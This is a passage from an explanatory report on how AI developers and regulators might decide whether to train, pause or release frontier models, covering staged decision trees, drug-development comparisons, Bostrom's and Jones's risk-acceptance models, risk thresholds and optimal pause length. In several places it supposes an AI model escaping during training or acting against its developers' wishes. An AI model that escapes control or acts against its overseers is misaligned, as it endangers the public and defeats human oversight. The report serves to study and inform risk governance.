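where Y is a normally distributed quantity with mean 0 and standard deviation σ, and the right-hand side is the average of Y over the cases where it is at least μ. When σ is close to 0 this becomes the familiar rule that the benefit should exceed the cost. When σ is more than about 1.25 times C, the company should continue even if it expects no benefit at all, since there is enough chance of very good news.

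Weitzman, Newey and Rabin, in *Sequential R&D strategy for synfuels*, applied the rule to American plans to make liquid fuel from coal. They argued that the government should ask whether the technology was promising enough to investigate further, instead of the all-or-nothing question of whether to launch a crash programme. On their main assumptions, the government should have kept paying for development even if it expected the fuel to cost up to $11 a barrel more than imported oil. They also suspected that three or four possible stopping points would give nearly the same answer as continuous review. If that holds for AI, a company wouldn't lose much by reviewing a project at a few gates instead of continuously.

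The same reasoning can justify training an AI model that will probably turn out too dangerous to release. In a variant of the worked example, the release risk is either 1 percent or 9 percent, with equal chances, and the company learns which during internal deployment. The average risk is 5 percent, just over break-even. If the company had to commit before training to releasing the model, the project would be worth −25.65. If it can stop, it will release only the safer model, which is worth 79, so reaching the release gate is worth half of that, 39.5. Working back through the earlier gates, internal deployment is worth 20.55 and training about 2.4. The company should therefore start training, even though a model that reaches the release gate has a 50 percent chance of being cancelled there.

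The decision at an early gate is therefore narrower than whether to deploy. In an example from *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026), a company called RobotCorp replaces a deployment decision with a project review. The head of product development decides whether to pay for more safety controls and evidence, and leaves deployment to a later gate.

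### What drug companies do, and why AI is different

Drug companies routinely use staged decisions. A new drug goes through Phase I trials, which mainly test safety in a small group, Phase II, which tests the dose and whether the drug works, and Phase III, which tests it in many more patients. The company then applies for approval. *Why Are Clinical Development Success Rates Falling?* (Chancellor, 2024) gives success rates for 2014 to 2023 of 47.3 percent in Phase I, 28.0 percent in Phase II, 55.0 percent in Phase III and 91.8 percent for approval applications. Multiplying these rates gives a drug entering Phase I a 6.7 percent chance of reaching the market. *IQVIA Institute's Global R&D Trends 2026 Report Finds Credible Signal* (Roland, 2026) reports that industry-wide success rates were no better in 2025 than in 2024.

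A low success rate at an early gate can be a sign of good decisions. The success rate of Phase I drug trials fell from over 75 percent in 2006–08 to under 40 percent in 2021–23. Chancellor links this to companies testing during Phase I for signs that a drug works, and dropping weak candidates before the expensive trials. But Phase III success fell too, so it is unclear whether the stricter early gates left companies with better drugs.

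Investors put such rates into their valuations. *The Health of Nations Fund* simulates a large portfolio of drug projects. When it lowers every phase's chance of success by a tenth, the average yearly return to shareholders falls from 12.0 to 10.3 percent. An AI developer could run the same check. Lowering the chances of success in training and internal deployment by a tenth would cut the value of the original three-stage project from 14.04 to about 8.1, and the company should still go ahead. Doubling the small catastrophe risks would make internal deployment worth −10.6, and the company should then not start training. Only the second change reverses the decision, so the analyst's effort is better spent on the catastrophe risks.

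The main difference between drug development and frontier AI is the risk of catastrophe. A failed stage of an AI project can itself be a catastrophe, whereas a failed drug trial can injure volunteers but mostly loses money. *Integration of microphysiological systems with computational and digital twin modeling* puts the cost of a new drug at over $1–2 billion, about three quarters of which is spent on failures.

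Roberts and Weitzman's model doesn't account for harm that happens before the company knows to stop. The final benefit in their model can be negative, but nobody ever suffers that loss, because the company can stop before the end. This is reasonable for a drug that would lose money on the market, but not for an AI model that escapes during training, because the company learns of the danger through the harm. Greater uncertainty makes a project more attractive in their model only because the company gets bad news in time to act on it.

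In management research, a real option is the right, but not the obligation, to make a later investment. *Pilot Early, Commit Late* (2026) draws on earlier research to list three conditions a sequence of decisions must meet to count as a real option: a credible right, a limited downside and a later decision that makes a difference. Frontier AI may not meet the second condition. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) argues that smarter-than-human AI could cause human extinction and that the world should halt development before it reaches dangerous levels. In a staged model, this view means that a later training run has a risk of catastrophe far above its break-even level, so no gate after the run could make up for starting it.

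*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* lists decision trees among the established techniques for managing risk, but describes their suitability for frontier AI as largely untested.

### Will the company really stop?

In the version of the example with an unknown release risk, training was worth starting only because the company would cancel the dangerous model. Suppose managers who learn that the risk is 9 percent sometimes release the model anyway. Each such release has an expected value of −89. If they do this more than about 8.5 percent of the time, the company should not have started training. An analyst who doubts that managers will stop should draw the release decision as a chance node.

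Evidence from drug companies gives some reason to doubt that organizations will stop projects when they should. *Excess Commitment in R&D* (Guenzel and Liu, 2023) examined more than 10,000 clinical trial projects and found that companies were less likely to drop a drug when its trial had run unexpectedly late, although a delay gives little reason to think a drug is more promising. A large delay (one standard deviation) lowered the chance of suspension from 28 to about 24 percent. The result held for delays caused by crowded trial sites, and the effect was larger when the same chief executive was in charge throughout.

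A company may also find it harder to stop when it has nothing else to sell. *Organizational Scope and Investment* (Guedj and Scharfstein, 2004) compared 235 cancer drug candidates and concluded that managers of young companies were reluctant to abandon their only viable drug, while established companies with several candidates dropped weak ones more readily. Guenzel and Liu found excess commitment in companies with many candidates as well, so having alternatives doesn't guarantee that a company will stop when it should. OpenAI already had GPT-6 Astra on the market when it cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra. A developer whose next model is its only way to match a competitor would find the same decision harder.

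A deeper obstacle, according to Adner and Levinthal (2004) in *What Is Not a Real Option*, is that nobody can prove a project will never work. A failed test shows only that this approach has not worked yet, so the team can always ask for more time. Managers at one technology firm told them of a "death row" of projects that the company had agreed to end but kept reprieving. They warn that investments justified by the option to stop can destroy value when the company doesn't use that option. Their remedy is to set the criteria and deadlines for stopping before the project begins, though a company that does this may discard useful discoveries from a project that missed its original goal.

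A pause in AI development can become one of these reprieves. Each month of extra safety work may look worthwhile when the team proposes it, even if the model never becomes safe enough. Existing policies don't always prevent this. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes one developer's promise to stop development if a model reaches the critical risk threshold and the developer cannot mitigate the risk. The assessors gave its go/no-go procedure a fairly high mark of 75 percent but wanted more detail on who decides and when. Without a deadline, the developer could keep working on a critical model indefinitely, because it would never have to concede that mitigation was impossible.

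## How should success and catastrophe be valued, and how much risk does that justify?

The break-even risk depends on the ratio of the benefit to the loss. If a successful release is worth B, a catastrophe costs L and stopping is worth 0, a company should release as long as the risk of catastrophe q satisfies

q < B / (B + L).

In the worked example the benefit was 100 and the loss 2,000, so the break-even risk was 4.8 percent. If the loss were 20,000, the break-even risk would fall to about 0.5 percent. Releasing the same model, with the same 2 percent risk, would then be worth −302 instead of 58, and the company should not start training it.

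Whether a catastrophe is 20 or 200 times as bad as success is good is a value judgement that no test of the model can settle. Published judgements differ by much more than a factor of ten. Some imply that a risk of over 90 percent is worth taking to get very powerful AI, while others imply that a risk of 1 in a million is too high.

### More years of life for people alive today

Bostrom starts with a simple choice between launching superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) immediately and never launching it. He counts only the years of life of people who are alive now. They have about 40 years left on average, since global life expectancy is roughly 73 and the median person is a little over 30. If the launch succeeds, he assumes that medicine gives everyone the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, about 0.07 percent a year. Someone with that death rate at every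 age would live another 1,400 years on average. If the launch fails, everyone dies at once. Launching therefore raises life expectancy if

(1 − q) × 1,400 > 40,

which holds for any q below about 97 percent.

The general formula allows for other death rates and for a change in the quality of life. A constant yearly death rate m gives an average remaining life of 1/m years. Let m₀ be the death rate without superintelligence and m₁ the rate after a successful launch, and let w₀ and w₁ be the quality of a year of life in each case. Launching is better if (1 − q) × w₁/m₁ is greater than w₀/m₀, or

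q < 1 − (w₀ × m₁) / (w₁ × m₀).

If life after success were twice as good, the limit would rise only from 97.1 to 98.6 percent. The length of life matters far more. If success extended the average remaining life from 40 years to just 60, the limit would be 33 percent.

The calculation also treats the thousandth extra year as being as valuable as the first. Bostrom notes that few people would accept a coin flip between doubling their remaining life and dying immediately. A standard adjustment values a life of T years at T^(1−γ), where a larger γ means more caution. For his more detailed models, Bostrom takes γ = 0.26 from research in health economics. In the simple choice, this value lowers the limit for launching only to about 93 percent. But someone with that γ would still accept a 40 percent chance of immediate death to double their remaining life, which is probably more than most people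 would accept. For someone who would accept at most a 13 percent chance of death in that gamble (γ = 0.8), the limit for launching falls to about 51 percent.

The simple model shows only that, given its assumptions, launching would raise life expectancy at risks of up to 97 percent. Bostrom has said it is not meant to show that a risk that high is acceptable. He writes in the paper that its analysis does not by itself support any particular policy, and he warned when he introduced it online that it leaves out other important factors, including the interests of future generations, which he set aside for later work.

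### Objections to counting life-years

Many critics of the paper thought future generations were too important to set aside. Plenty of living people want humanity to continue after they die, so even a calculation about living people arguably has to include that wish. Bostrom replied that he was working out one part of a broader moral view, and that governments give much more weight to their current citizens than to people who might live in the distant future. Most budgets reflect this, but a government can care less about future people than living ones and still care about preventing extinction. The simple model counts only the years of life that people now alive would lose if humanity ended.

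People also want things that life-years don't measure, such as happy lives for their children or a world they can understand. Bostrom argues that concern for relatives roughly cancels out, since a grandmother may want to delay superintelligence for her grandchildren's sake, but her grandchildren may want to speed it up for hers. Haggstrom, in *Full speed ahead!*, objects that this covers only relatives who are already alive. He also doubts that the average person would accept even a 1 percent risk of an AI apocalypse for the prospect of living to 1,000. This is a guess, not a survey result, but it fairly challenges a method that infers what people should accept without asking them.

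Consent is a further problem. Bostrom compares launching superintelligence to risky surgery for a fatal illness, but a surgeon needs the patient's agreement. Haggstrom would require the informed consent of a solid majority of the world's population, and concedes that requiring everyone's consent would amount to a ban. A majority vote would still impose the risk on people who voted against it. Many public decisions do this, but few of them could kill everyone who opposed them.

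The average life expectancy can hide large conflicts between people. Suppose success added 20 years to everyone's life. Someone with 10 years left would gain from launching at any risk below 67 percent, while someone with 60 years left would gain only at a risk below 25 percent. Bostrom argues that giving extra weight to the worst off would generally favour an earlier launch, because people who are old, sick or poor have less to lose and less time to wait.

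That argument assumes that the worst off would share in the benefits, which critics doubted. If only 1 person in 100 received the 1,400-year life and everyone else still had 40 years, the average after success would be 53.6 years. The limit would fall from 97 percent to about 25 percent.

A related objection draws on a footnote in which Bostrom says the risk can also stand for the expected share of the population that dies. A 97 percent chance that everyone dies then counts the same as the certain death of 97 percent of people, with long lives for the remaining 3 percent. Most people would find the second option monstrous, but anyone who cares about future generations should think the first is even worse, because it will probably leave no one to have descendants. Bostrom answered that killing a random part of the population may be morally different from letting technology advance, even if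 the numbers match. He added that the second option guarantees very unequal outcomes, which some people object to in itself. Both replies rely on moral considerations outside the model, so they are also reasons not to treat its 97 percent as a limit on acceptable risk.

Some critics argued that failure could be worse than death, for example if a small group used AI to dominate everyone else permanently. If failure were as bad as 1,400 years of life are good, the highest acceptable risk of failure would be about 49 percent.

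### How much is extra wealth worth?

The economist Charles Jones weighs the risk of extinction mainly against faster economic growth. Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, supposes that society can run an advanced AI for T years. This multiplies consumption per person by e^(gT), where g is the growth rate, and humanity survives with probability e^(−δT), where δ is the yearly risk. One more year of AI raises consumption by a fraction g but puts everyone's life at risk with probability δ. Society should therefore keep going until

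v(c) = g/δ, where v(c) = u(c) / (u′(c) × c).

Here u(c) is a person's well-being at consumption c, and u′(c) is the extra well-being from a little more consumption. The ratio v(c) is the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption. Jones puts it at about 6 in the United States, where a year of life is worth around $250,000 and a person consumes about $40,000 a year.

Suppose AI brings 10 percent growth and a 1 percent yearly risk of extinction, so that g/δ is 10. Society should run the AI until people are so rich that a year of life is worth 10 years of consumption. How long that takes depends on how quickly marginal utility diminishes, meaning how much less well-being each extra dollar adds than the last. Jones measures this with γ as well, but applies it to consumption instead of years of life.

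When γ is 1, every doubling of consumption adds the same amount of well-being. Society should then run the AI for 40 years, which makes people 55 times richer and carries a 33 percent chance of extinction. When γ is 2, well-being approaches a ceiling as consumption grows. Society should then stop after 4.5 years, with people 57 percent richer and a 4 percent chance of extinction. If the yearly risk of extinction is 2 percent instead of 1 percent, g/δ falls to 5, and society should not run the AI at all, whatever the value of γ. Jones made up both yearly risks for illustration.

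In a second version, society takes the whole risk at once and then has the AI for good. It should go ahead if the risk is below

1 − (value of the future without AI) / (value of the future with AI).

Bostrom's formula has the same form but measures value in quality-adjusted life years. Jones assumes that without AI the economy grows by 2 percent a year and 1 percent of people die each year. The table shows the highest risk worth taking.

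| γ | 10% growth | Infinite consumption | 10% growth, death rate halved | Infinite consumption, death rate halved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 93.4% | 57.2% | 95.1% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29.0% | 30.4% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 26.5% | 26.9% |

With γ at 2 or 3, even infinite wealth justifies only a small risk, because people who are already fairly rich are close to the maximum utility that wealth can provide. Longer lives justify a much larger risk, because a lower death rate directly offsets the risk of dying from AI, whereas extra wealth adds less utility the richer people already are. This explains most of the gap between Jones's cautious results and Bostrom's, because Bostrom assumes that success would make lives 35 times longer.

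Economists often use values of γ above 1. Jones finds the results unappealing when γ is 1 or less, because they imply that any risk short of certain extinction is worth taking for infinite consumption. The model also implies that poorer people should accept more risk than richer people, since extra consumption is worth more to them. This raises a question of fairness, because the people who run AI companies are mostly rich and the risk falls on everyone.

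Neither author's limit applies directly to a company deciding whether to release its next model. One model would bring only a small part of the gains they describe, and holding it back would not end AI development. A company using their reasoning should count only what this release adds. For example, if the release makes a cure available three months sooner, the benefit is the good the cure does in those three months.

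### Giving great weight to future generations

Longtermists hold that improving the distant future should be a central moral priority, largely because so many people could live in it. According to *Why I reject the longtermist argument against accelerating*, the special weight that many people give to extinction risk comes from Bostrom's 2003 essay *Astronomical Waste*. He showed there that even very long delays to technology could be worthwhile if they lowered the risk of extinction. His recent paper therefore differs from his earlier work mainly in whose interests it counts.

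Haggstrom quotes Bostrom's claim, from another paper published in 2013, that reducing the risk of extinction by a millionth of a percentage point would be worth at least a hundred times as much as a million lives. That values a reduction of 1 in 100 million at 100 million lives or more, which implies that the future is worth at least 10¹⁶ lives (ten million billion).

This changes the case for delay completely. About 170,000 people die every day, or 62 million a year. Suppose, generously, that superintelligence would save all of them. A year's delay would still be worthwhile if it reduced the risk of extinction by more than

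62,000,000 / 10¹⁶,

or about 6 in a billion, as long as it left the rest of the future intact. By the same standard, a benefit as valuable as saving all 8 billion people now alive would justify a risk of less than 1 in a million.

The argument supports delay better than it supports a permanent ban. If humanity needs advanced AI to survive other dangers or to reach such a large population, never building it could also mean losing most of the future. The argument depends heavily on the 10¹⁶ figure, which nobody can check, and on the premise that creating a happy person is as good as saving one, which many philosophers reject.

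Shulman and Thornley, in *Longtermism's Limited Role*, point out that the longtermist argument would require governments to reduce extinction risk even if that demanded extreme sacrifices from people alive today. They conclude that democratic governments cannot base policy on it. They also think governments don't need it, because ordinary cost-benefit analysis already justifies spending much more on preventing catastrophes.

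Jones (2025) similarly concludes, in the published version of *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, that spending at least 1 percent of output a year on reducing AI risk is worthwhile in most of the cases considered, even if future generations are given no weight. According to Jones, American policymakers value a life at around $10 million, so avoiding a 1 percent risk of death is worth $100,000 per person, which is more than a year's economic output per person. During the Covid-19 pandemic, the United States gave up about 4 percent of its output to address a mortality risk of roughly 0.3 percent.

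This is compatible with Bostrom's analysis, which also counts only living people and often favours speed. Jones asks how much money to spend on making AI safer, while Bostrom asks whether to accept the risk that remains, so someone could consistently spend heavily on safety and still launch.

Giving the future more weight can lower or raise the acceptable risk, depending on what AI provides. When Jones discounts the future less, the highest risk worth taking for infinite consumption falls from 7.1 to 3.1 percent with γ at 2. If AI also halves the death rate, the same change in discounting raises the limit from 30.4 to 91.2 percent, because future people would also live longer and there would be more of them. That result depends on treating a 10 percent chance of extinction as no worse than the certain death of 10 percent of the population. Jones acknowledges that many people would disagree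 and that their view could lead to lower limits.

### Why a company's payoffs differ from society's

A company receives only part of the benefit of its models, and customers and the wider public receive the rest. It also bears only part of the harm, because it can lose no more than its reputation and everything it owns, however many people it has hurt.

Suppose a release would bring society a benefit of 100 or a loss of 2,000, as in the worked example. The company earns 30 of the benefit, and it would go bankrupt in a catastrophe and lose 50. Its own break-even risk is

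30 / (30 + 50) = 37.5 percent,

compared with 4.8 percent for society. At a risk of 10 percent, the release would be worth 22 to the company and −110 to society. A manager who calculated perfectly and cared only about shareholders would release the model.

A law that made the company pay for harm could bring its break-even risk into line with society's. Because the company receives 30 percent of the benefit, it would have to bear 30 percent of the loss, or 600, for the two to match. But a company worth 50 cannot pay 600, so it would need insurance or a large sum set aside in advance. Neither would help with extinction, since nobody would be left to receive the payment.

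The company's staff would also die in such a catastrophe, which gives them a personal reason to be careful. But each would lose one life, like everyone else, and might gain far more than most people from success. Bostrom mentions profit and glory as rewards for those who take part in a successful launch.

A company can also be too cautious from society's point of view. It might hold back a useful model because it could lose more from a minor but embarrassing harm, through lost customers, than the public would. Its revenue can also be smaller than the public benefit, for example when a model helps scientists make discoveries that anyone can use.

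An analyst should state whose payoffs a decision tree contains. If the company uses its own payoffs, the tree shows what is good for the company, and a positive result is only weak evidence that the public should welcome the release.

### Setting a limit on risk instead of a price

A company or regulator can avoid putting a price on catastrophe by fixing the highest probability of it that they will accept. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024) call such a limit a risk threshold in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*. Unlike a capability threshold, a risk threshold directly specifies the acceptable probability of a harm of a given severity.

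Other industries have used numerical limits on risk for decades. In American aviation, the chance of a failure that would prevent a safe flight and landing should be no more than 1 in a billion per hour of flight. For nuclear plants in the United Kingdom, a yearly risk of death to a member of the public is unacceptable above 1 in 10,000 and broadly acceptable below 1 in a million. Many regulators limit an individual's risk of death to 1 in a million a year.

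Regulators agree much less about accidents that kill many people at once. The acceptable yearly chance of an accident with 1,000 deaths ranges from 1 in a million to 1 in 100 billion, depending on the industry and country. If the most lenient of these limits were applied to AI and reduced in proportion to the number of deaths, the acceptable chance of killing 8 billion people would be about 1 in 8 trillion a year, a limit that no developer could show it had met.

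At least one advocate of stricter rules has since proposed a limit of 1 in a million on the chance that a new AI system takes over and causes extinction or something comparably bad. This limit is far below the risks that Bostrom's and Jones's calculations can justify, but close to what the longtermist valuation implies. It is also very hard to verify with current methods that a system meets it.

Koessler and colleagues note that once companies have seen a risk estimate, they have strong incentives to decide that the risk is acceptable. A limit fixed in advance makes this harder. It can also hold different dangers to the same standard, so that a company isn't much stricter about biological misuse than about cyberattacks. And it lets the company choose the cheapest way to get below the limit.

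The main argument against relying on such limits is that nobody can yet estimate the risks of frontier AI reliably. A strict limit also gives companies a reason to produce low estimates. The paper suggests requiring outside assessors, or asking separate experts about each step towards a harm so that no single person controls the result. For now, it recommends that companies use risk thresholds mainly to help set capability thresholds, and as only one consideration in each decision. It describes regulators as the most legitimate bodies to set the limits eventually.

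The wording of a risk limit can matter as much as the number. If the limit is 1 in 10,000 per model and a company releases 50 models a year, the company can create about a 0.5 percent chance of catastrophe each year without breaking the rule. A yearly limit for the whole company would prevent this. The regulator also has to define what counts as risk added by the model. If companies may ignore any danger that their competitors would create anyway, each can justify a reckless release by arguing that another company would have made a similar one.

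A fixed limit on risk still requires valuing success and catastrophe, because the limit implies how bad a catastrophe is relative to the benefit of a release. If a release has a benefit of 100, refusing any risk above 1 in a million makes sense only if a catastrophe would be a loss of about 100 million in the same units. The same limit applied to a release with a benefit of 1 implies a loss of only 1 million. Regulators who set a single limit for both releases are therefore valuing the same catastrophe in two different ways. That inconsistency may be worth accepting if the alternative is to let companies argue for more risk by promising larger benefits.

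Many industries combine the two approaches. They treat any risk above an upper limit as unacceptable whatever the benefit, and require companies to make risks below it "as low as reasonably practicable", which means reducing them until further reductions would cost grossly more than they are worth. With an upper limit of 1 percent, the company in the worked example could not release its model at a risk of 2 percent, even though the expected value is positive. It would have to pause and halve the risk first, which was also the better choice on expected value. If the losses from pausing outweighed the benefit of the lower risk, expected value would favour immediate release, but the company would still have to obey the limit.

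## How long should a pause last if it makes the next step safer?

In the worked example, a pause before release halved the risk from 2 to 1 percent and cut the benefit from 100 to 90. Suppose the company can pause again with the same proportional effects. After two pauses the risk is 0.5 percent and the benefit is 81, so release is worth

0.995 × 81 − 0.005 × 2,000 = 70.6,

slightly more than the 69.1 after one pause. After a third pause it would be worth only 67.7, so the company should pause twice and then release. Each pause costs about a tenth of the benefit, while the risk left to remove keeps halving.

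The general rule is to keep waiting until another month of safety work would prevent less expected harm than the delay would cause. Researchers who apply this rule to very powerful AI reach answers ranging from launching immediately to waiting decades, mainly because they make different assumptions about how much harm delay causes and how fast safety work proceeds.

### When to stop waiting

In Bostrom's life-expectancy model, waiting is costly because people die before superintelligence can help them. As before, m₀ is the yearly death rate without superintelligence and m₁ the rate after a successful launch. P is the chance that a launch would kill everyone, and safety work reduces P at a proportional rate of k a year. If the launch comes after t years, people's average remaining life is

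(1 − e^(−m₀t)) / m₀ + e^(−m₀t) × (1 − P) / m₁.

The first term is the time people can expect to live before the launch. The second is the chance of living until then, multiplied by the chance that the launch succeeds and by the length of life afterwards. Differentiating with respect to t shows that a longer wait is better as long as

kP + m₁ > m₀(1 − P).

On the left, kP is how much another year of safety work lowers the risk, and m₁ is a small credit for the ordinary year of life that people have while they wait. On the right, m₀(1 − P) is the chance that someone dies during the year and misses a launch that would have succeeded. The two sides are equal when

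P = (m₀ − m₁) / (k + m₀).

Bostrom sets m₀ at 1/40 and m₁ at 1/1,400. If safety work removes 10 percent of the remaining risk each year (so k is about 0.105), the launch should happen when the risk has fallen to about 19 percent. That takes 9.4 years if the risk starts at 50 percent. The table gives the launch risk from this formula and the waits Bostrom reports.

| Share of risk removed each year | Risk at which to launch | Wait if risk starts at 20% | Wait from 50% | Wait from 80% | Wait from 99% |
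|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 93% | None | None | None | 58.1 years |
| 1% | 69% | None | None | 14.3 years | 35.5 years |
| 10% | 19% | 8.1 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years | 15.9 years |
| 50% | 3.4% | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years | 4.9 years |
| 90% | 1.0% | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years | 2.0 years |
| 99% | 0.5% | 9.5 months | 11.9 months | 1.1 years | 1.1 years |

Very slow and very fast safety work both favour little or no waiting. With a starting risk of 50 percent, if safety work removes only 1 percent of the risk a year, waiting a year lowers the risk by half a percentage point, but each person has a 1.25 percent chance of dying that year and missing a successful launch, so waiting isn't worth it. If safety work removes 99 percent a year, the risk falls to 0.5 percent within a year, and there is little reason to wait longer. From the same starting risk, the best wait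 is longest, at about 9.6 years, when safety work removes around 8 percent of the risk a year.

When the starting risk is low, safety work has to reduce it extremely fast to justify any delay. If the risk starts at 1 percent, safety work would have to remove more than 90 percent of it a year.

The best wait depends most on the model's other assumptions when safety work is slow. With a starting risk of 50 percent and 1 percent progress a year, launching at once is best in the basic model. If people value future years 3 percent less for each year they are away, the best wait is 29.1 years, because the centuries of life after a successful launch count for less. If life after success is also twice as good, launching at once is best again. Adding the mild caution that Bostrom takes from health economics raises the best wait to 4.4 years. At 50 percent progress a year, the best wait is between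 3.2 and 3.9 years in all four versions.

These waits all depend on the assumption that a launch would nearly end death from ageing. If success extended the average remaining life from 40 years to only 60, the launch risk at 10 percent progress would be about 6 percent instead of 19 percent. A company therefore can't apply the 19 percent to its next model, which would extend lives much less.

### A planner who cares only about survival

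Damon Binder published a simpler model in 2021, which Bostrom cites. Binder's planner wants only to maximise the chance that humanity survives and flourishes. Waiting is costly because something else, such as a nuclear war or an engineered pandemic, might wipe humanity out first. The planner should launch when

kP = r(1 − P),

where r is the yearly background risk of extinction. This is Bostrom's condition with r in place of m₀ and without the small term m₁.

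The change matters a great deal because r is much smaller than m₀. About one person in 40 dies each year in Bostrom's model, but humanity's chance of ending in a given year is much lower. If r is 0.1 percent and safety work again removes 10 percent of the remaining risk each year, Binder's planner launches when the risk falls to about 1 percent. From a starting risk of 50 percent, that takes about 38 years instead of 9. Both planners make the same forecasts about AI and follow the same rule. They disagree only about whether to count the deaths of living people or the end of humanity.

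A planner who expected other dangers to grow would wait less. With a background extinction risk of 1 percent a year, the launch risk rises to about 9 percent.

### Pausing once the system exists

The pace of safety work will probably vary. Before anyone has built a superintelligent system, researchers have to study weaker ones and hope the lessons carry over. Once the system exists, they can test it under restrictions, look for faults in its weights and use it to help with the research. Bostrom therefore expects a burst of progress at that point, followed by diminishing returns as researchers solve the easier problems.

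In Bostrom's multiphase model, the risk falls at a rate of 70 percent a year for the first 3.6 months after the system is ready, 25 percent a year for the next year, 5 or 10 percent a year for five more years, and 2 percent a year after that. The table shows the best pause in some of his scenarios, counted from the day the system is ready. All use 5 percent for the five-year phase. In scenarios where the system is still years away, the risk also falls by 5 percent a year until the system is ready.

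| Time until the system is ready | Best pause if risk today is 5% | 20% | 50% | 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.6 months | 1.3 years | 1.3 years | 6.3 years |
| 5 years | 3.6 months | 9.4 months | 1.3 years | 2.2 years |
| 10 years | 1.2 months | 3.6 months | 1.3 years | 1.3 years |
| 20 years | None | 3.6 months | 11.1 months | 1.3 years |

Many of the pauses last exactly 3.6 months, 1.3 years or 6.3 years because Bostrom assumes that safety progress slows at those points. If the initial burst of progress lasted two years instead of 3.6 months, many of the recommended pauses would be longer. The table is therefore better evidence that a pause should end when safety work slows than it is for any particular length.

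A short pause can also leave a very large risk. If the system is ready now and the risk is 50 percent, the first 1.3 years of safety work lower it to about 26 percent. Launching is then the best choice in the model, because further progress of 5 percent a year is too slow to make up for the people who would die during a longer pause.

Bostrom's advice to hurry before the pause comes from a version of his model in which the planner can also choose how soon the system arrives. If the system would normally take five years and the risk today is 20 or 50 percent, the best plan is to build it at once, if possible, and then pause for 1.3 years. At a risk of 80 percent, hurrying no longer helps.

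The best length for a pause also depends on the background death rate. With the system ready now and a risk of 80 percent, the best pause is 6.3 years. It would fall to 2.6 years if nearly finished AI made the world more dangerous and doubled the death rate, and rise to 18 years if medicine cut the death rate to the level Bostrom expects after a successful launch.

The model has no separate term for the danger that the finished system escapes or that someone steals it during the pause. A higher death rate can represent that danger, but doubling the rate may be far too small an increase for a system that could kill everyone. Companies have already lost control of much weaker AI models during testing.

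### Pausing now or on a condition

If safety work is most productive when researchers have the strongest models to study, a pause today may use up time that would be more useful later. This is one argument for a conditional pause, which starts only when tests show that a model has reached a stated level of danger and ends when the developer shows that its safeguards are good enough. People who disagree about how dangerous today's models are can still agree to stop if a model fails such a test. Companies may also accept the rule more easily because it doesn't require them to give anything up yet.

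Noahpinion's *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* takes this approach to the automation of AI research. Governments would first specify the level of automation at which severe risks become likely. They would give companies incentives to shift their resources only if a company passed that level.

An immediate pause is simpler to explain and harder to evade than a conditional one. A conditional pause fails if the tests miss the danger or if the developer finds a way to score just under the limit. A model may also already be dangerous by the time it is tested. Setting the limit well below the dangerous level reduces that risk but causes some unnecessary pauses. The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* (2026) warns that a government that plans to slow down later may change its mind, or may not agree that the moment has come until it has passed. The group's members disagree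 about whether to slow development sharply now, but all favour a moderate slowdown as practice.

The group proposes four ways for the US government to slow the leading companies:

- a temporary halt to improving frontier models, with all computing power going to customers;
- minimum shares of computing power, such as 70 percent for customers and 25 percent for safety research that the company publishes;
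- a rule that companies may use only older models for AI research, such as models that finished training at least nine months earlier;
- a cap on risk, such as a 1 percent chance of existential catastrophe per company per month, with outside assessors making the estimates.

The AI Futures Project considers the risk cap the best in principle. Fixed shares of computing power gain most of their time while models are still fairly weak, but the group thinks time is more useful later, when the danger is greater and the models can help with safety research. A cap also rewards a company for using a safer but less efficient design. But it depends on assessors who can resist pressure from the companies to understate the risk.

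The group acknowledges that a limit of 1 percent a month is extraordinarily high by aviation standards. It comes from an estimate of what American companies could achieve without losing their lead over China, not from a judgement about what the public should accept.

### Danger per month and danger per step

A monthly cap limits the hazard rate, the chance per unit of time that a catastrophe happens, given that it has not happened yet. Hazards are convenient because an analyst can simply add them together. Twelve months at 0.01 a month give a cumulative hazard H of 0.12. The probability of a catastrophe during the year is

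1 − e^(−H) = 1 − e^(−0.12),

or about 11 percent. It is slightly less than 12 percent because a catastrophe can't happen for the first time twice. A 75 percent probability corresponds to a cumulative hazard of about 1.39.

Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, divides the danger into two parts. State hazard is the danger per month of having a model of given capability, which may escape or act against its developers' wishes on any day it is running. Step hazard is the danger of each advance to a stronger model, whose behaviour nobody knows yet. The total hazard per month is

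λ = (a + b × v) × e^(−S),

where a is the state hazard, b is the step hazard per unit of capability gained, v is the number of units gained per month, and S is the stock of safety knowledge. Adding 0.69 to S halves the hazard of the current model and every later one.

Slowing down prolongs exposure to the state hazard without changing the number of steps. Suppose a company plans ten advances, each with a step hazard of 0.01, and the state hazard is 0.005 a month. At one advance a month, the cumulative hazard is 0.10 from the steps plus 0.05 from the state, or 0.15. At half that speed, the company spends twice as long with dangerous models, so the state contribution doubles to 0.10 and the total rises to 0.20. The slower plan is safer only if the extra time produces enough safety knowledge to cut the average hazard by more than a quarter.

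The same reasoning gives a test for a short pause. If development later resumes on the same path, the pause lowers the total danger when

m × A > w,

where m is the safety knowledge gained per month of pause, A is the cumulative hazard still ahead, and w is the monthly hazard of keeping the current model. As in Bostrom's and Binder's conditions, the gain from safety work has to exceed the danger of waiting. But w now includes danger from the AI model itself.

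### Keeping both a risk ceiling and a deadline

A regulator might want to promise that the monthly hazard will never exceed a ceiling and that development will not fall so far behind that a rival takes the lead. Gan asks when a regulator can keep both promises without knowing how productive safety research will be.

The model covers the period from AI that can do all software engineering to AI that beats top experts at nearly every cognitive task. At full speed, this period lasts 18 months and the risk of catastrophe is 75 percent, an illustrative figure from the AI Futures Project. Other forecasters give much lower figures. In the model, three quarters of the risk falls in the last three months. The developer uses half its computing power for capability research, 5 percent for safety research and the rest for serving customers, and its total computing power doubles every six months.

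Gan estimates the productivity of safety research from another of the AI Futures Project's judgements, that outside assessors and a cap on risk could reduce the 75 percent to about 40 percent. Gan assumes that this regime has the same effect as a 12-month pause at the start. This implies that each month of safety research at the usual 5 percent share removes 8.3 percent of all later hazard.

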